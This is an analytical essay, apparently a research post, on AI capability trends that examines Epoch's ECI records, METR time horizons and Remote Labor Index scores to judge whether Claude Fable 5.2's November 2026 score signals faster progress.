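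Progress can differ between subjects even within one model. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on the mathematics version of the index and 164 on the software version. The 6-point difference equals about five months of progress at the recent pace, so the choice of subject could easily make an ordinary release look ahead of the trend.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models at first struggled to beat the strategy video game Slay the Spire, but six months later won more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. This shows that fast progress isn't confined to math and code. But a game, like many math and coding problems, has a clear result that a program can check, so this gain is weak evidence of progress on tasks such as writing or giving advice.

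### A fast trend made mostly of small steps

The table lists every model that raised the overall ECI record from GPT-4 to June 2026, using Epoch's September data.

| Date | Model | ECI | Rise in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | – |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 1.1 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 1.2 |
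| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 2.8 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 2.0 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 1.2 |
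| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 2.3 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 3.2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0.8 |

The first two reasoning models to set a record raised it by more than 6 points each. None of the 11 record-setting models after them raised it by much more than 3. Even so, those 11 gains add up to almost 20 points in under 18 months, or about 13 points a year, so the fast pace didn't depend on the two large gains of 2024.

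Steps after o1 averaged 1.8 points and came about every seven weeks. Many are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, but the total gain is much more certain because Fable 5's interval is far above o1's.

GPT-4 may have been a larger step than any in the table. In Epoch's earlier dataset it scores 7 points above GPT-3.5, though each score is uncertain by more than that. The two models are dated a year apart in that dataset, so the step between them could be very large even if the trend was slow.

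A person who follows individual releases could easily miss the speed-up. The move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 brought one big improvement in a year, while the record-holders of 2025 brought seven modest ones that together raised the record by more than 12 points.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

Comparing numbered generations of GPT gives a longer view, but few benchmarks cover all of them. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5, models scored close to the maximum on most of the tests on which GPT-3, released in 2020, had achieved a meaningful score. For example, o3 scored 93% on MMLU, and o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, scored 99% on HumanEval. Epoch AI therefore compared each generation with the previous one on tests that people cared about at the time and that the older model had struggled with. It found dramatic gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But because the tests differed,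 the results don't show which gain was larger, and choosing tests that the older model did badly on makes every gain look big.

METR's time horizon avoids much of this problem because it expresses results in human working time. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The second gain was smaller but took less time.

| Step | Growth in time horizon | Doublings | Time between releases | Time per doubling |
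|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 36-fold | 5.2 | About 33 months | 6.4 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 25-fold | 4.6 | 29 months | 6.2 months |

By this measure, the average pace was almost the same in both periods. That is consistent with the speed-up of 2024, because the second period includes a slow year and a half before the reasoning models and a fast year after them. Only 4 of the 24 ECI points gained between GPT-4 and GPT-5 came before September 2024.

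The two measures agree fairly well on the total gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. At 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, the 24-point gain would be almost five doublings, or a 27-fold increase, close to METR's 25-fold. The agreement is partly circular, because these models were among those used to compare the two measures.

By early 2026 the time horizon was doubling about every three months. At that rate it grows 16-fold in a year, compared with fourfold if it doubled every six months. The ECI trend implies a somewhat slower doubling time of 4.3 months, since ECI rises 14 points a year and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to 5 points.

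GPT-5 could seem a smaller advance than GPT-4 because people had already used the models released in between. It scored only 2.5 points higher than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. It scored 24 points higher than GPT-4, but the public had received that gain in ten steps from three companies.

### Did the trend break in November 2026?

The September trend predicts a record of 167.9 for 9 November 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. The 90% prediction interval for a new record-holder on that day is about 164.4 to 173.9.

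Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Taken at face value, the new score was 6 points above the trend, or five months ahead of it, and at the upper edge of the interval. If the trend still held, a new record-holder would score that high only about one time in 20.

But the forecast and the result come from different versions of the index, because Epoch changed how it calculates scores in between. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains the change. Bogaart and colleagues report that the change moved scores by about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

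The best models' scores seem to have risen by more than that. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, so it gained 3 points by November. Claude Fable 5.1 had already risen from 164 to 166 by 23 October, before Epoch announced the new method. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 in the September data but 162 in Lee's comparison. The table shows where Fable 5.2 would be on the September scale with different corrections.

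| Assumed rise of the scale since September | Reason | Fable 5.2, corrected | Points above the trend | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | No correction | 174 | 6.1 | 5 |
| 1 point | Average effect of the new method | 173 | 5.1 | 4 |
| 3 points | GPT-6 Astra's rise since Lee's comparison | 171 | 3.1 | 2½ |
| 4 points | The same, plus GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier rise | 170 | 2.1 | 2 |

A correction of 2 to 4 points is most plausible. It would put Fable 5.2 about two to three and a half months ahead of the trend, inside the prediction interval. The larger corrections may be too big, because some of GPT-6 Astra's rise could come from new test results for that model rather than a change in the scale. All the published scores are also rounded to whole points.

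The 5-point step from GPT-6 Astra to Fable 5.2 needs no such correction, because both scores come from the same version of the index. It is the largest step since o1. At the usual pace, the record would have risen by about 2.6 points in the roughly nine weeks between the two releases.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole step. Using the new method, Epoch gives a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, which scored 166 in October. The gap between those two is only about 3 points, so a gap of 5 is probably real.

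However, Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new method's results depend on how Epoch treats perfect scores. In the logistic formula behind the index, only an infinitely capable model would be expected to score 100%, so Epoch has to count a perfect score as something slightly lower, such as 99% or 99.9%. Those two values differ by 2.3 in log-odds, as much as 50% and 91% do. Averaging many tests dilutes the effect, but it matters most for the strongest models because they have the most perfect scores.

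Even with the largest correction, Fable 5.2 is further above the trend than any of the 13 models used to fit it, the highest of which was o1, at 1.7 points. This comparison somewhat exaggerates how unusual Fable 5.2 is, because fitting the trend pulls it toward those 13 models. Fable 5.2 also wasn't the only new model since June. If three new record-holders each had an independent 5% chance of scoring above the interval, there would be a 14% chance that at least one did.

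Two later results make a pure accident less likely. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 eight days later, so the high score wasn't peculiar to one company. In early December, Anthropic reported an internal model's score on the AECI, its own variant of the index. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, notes that the model scored 186.3, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, about the same gain as from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

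A commenter, Aaron Staley, replied that the internal model was "on-trend", referring to the recent trend from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, which came out about two months apart. Before Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best AECI score had risen by about 15.5 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 7 points would have taken more than five months. However, Anthropic may have recalculated the scale since then, and the internal model has no release date, so it can't be placed on a trend of public models. The result therefore suggests a faster pace at Anthropic but doesn't measure it.

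If progress has sped up, one possible cause is that AI now does more of the research behind new models. Bogaart and colleagues mention this possibility but note that Fable 5.2's score is a single data point. A larger model is the most likely cause of the jump to Mythos Preview, but that explanation seems less likely this time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 is priced lower than Fable 5.1 and writes up to 30% faster, neither of which suggests a much bigger model.

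The evidence so far doesn't establish that progress has sped up. Fable 5.2 was probably ahead of the trend, but the old pace could still occasionally produce a lead that large. The next few months will be a better test. The September line reaches 171 at the end of January 2027 and 174 in mid-April. If no model clearly beats Fable 5.2 before the line catches up with it, November was a single large step. Several more records well above the line would be strong evidence that the pace had increased.

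### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The score is the share of projects on which human judges rate the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent scored 2.5% when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the test. In Anthropic's November 2026 comparison, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

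The score nearly doubled in about two months, but part of that gain is the usual effect of starting from a low score. Measured in log-odds, the score rose by 2.3 between 2.5% and 21%, which took about 11 months. It rose by just under 1.0 between 21% and 41.3%, which would have taken four and a half months at the earlier pace. Fable 5.2 was therefore about two and a half months ahead of the earlier trend on this test, close to its corrected lead over the ECI trend.

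The similarity could be a coincidence. The calculation uses only three scores, the first from the test's creators and the others from a developer, and agents' harnesses improved during the year as well as the models. Still, the result is useful because the test covers many kinds of work and doesn't depend on how Epoch scales its index.

A score of 41.3% also means that Fable 5.2's work fell short of the professional's on almost six projects in ten. Epoch's trials with its own work, including Hong's test of Fable 5.2, also suggest that models still fall short of professionals. Mantell and Stewart report that in an earlier trial, in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate its work.
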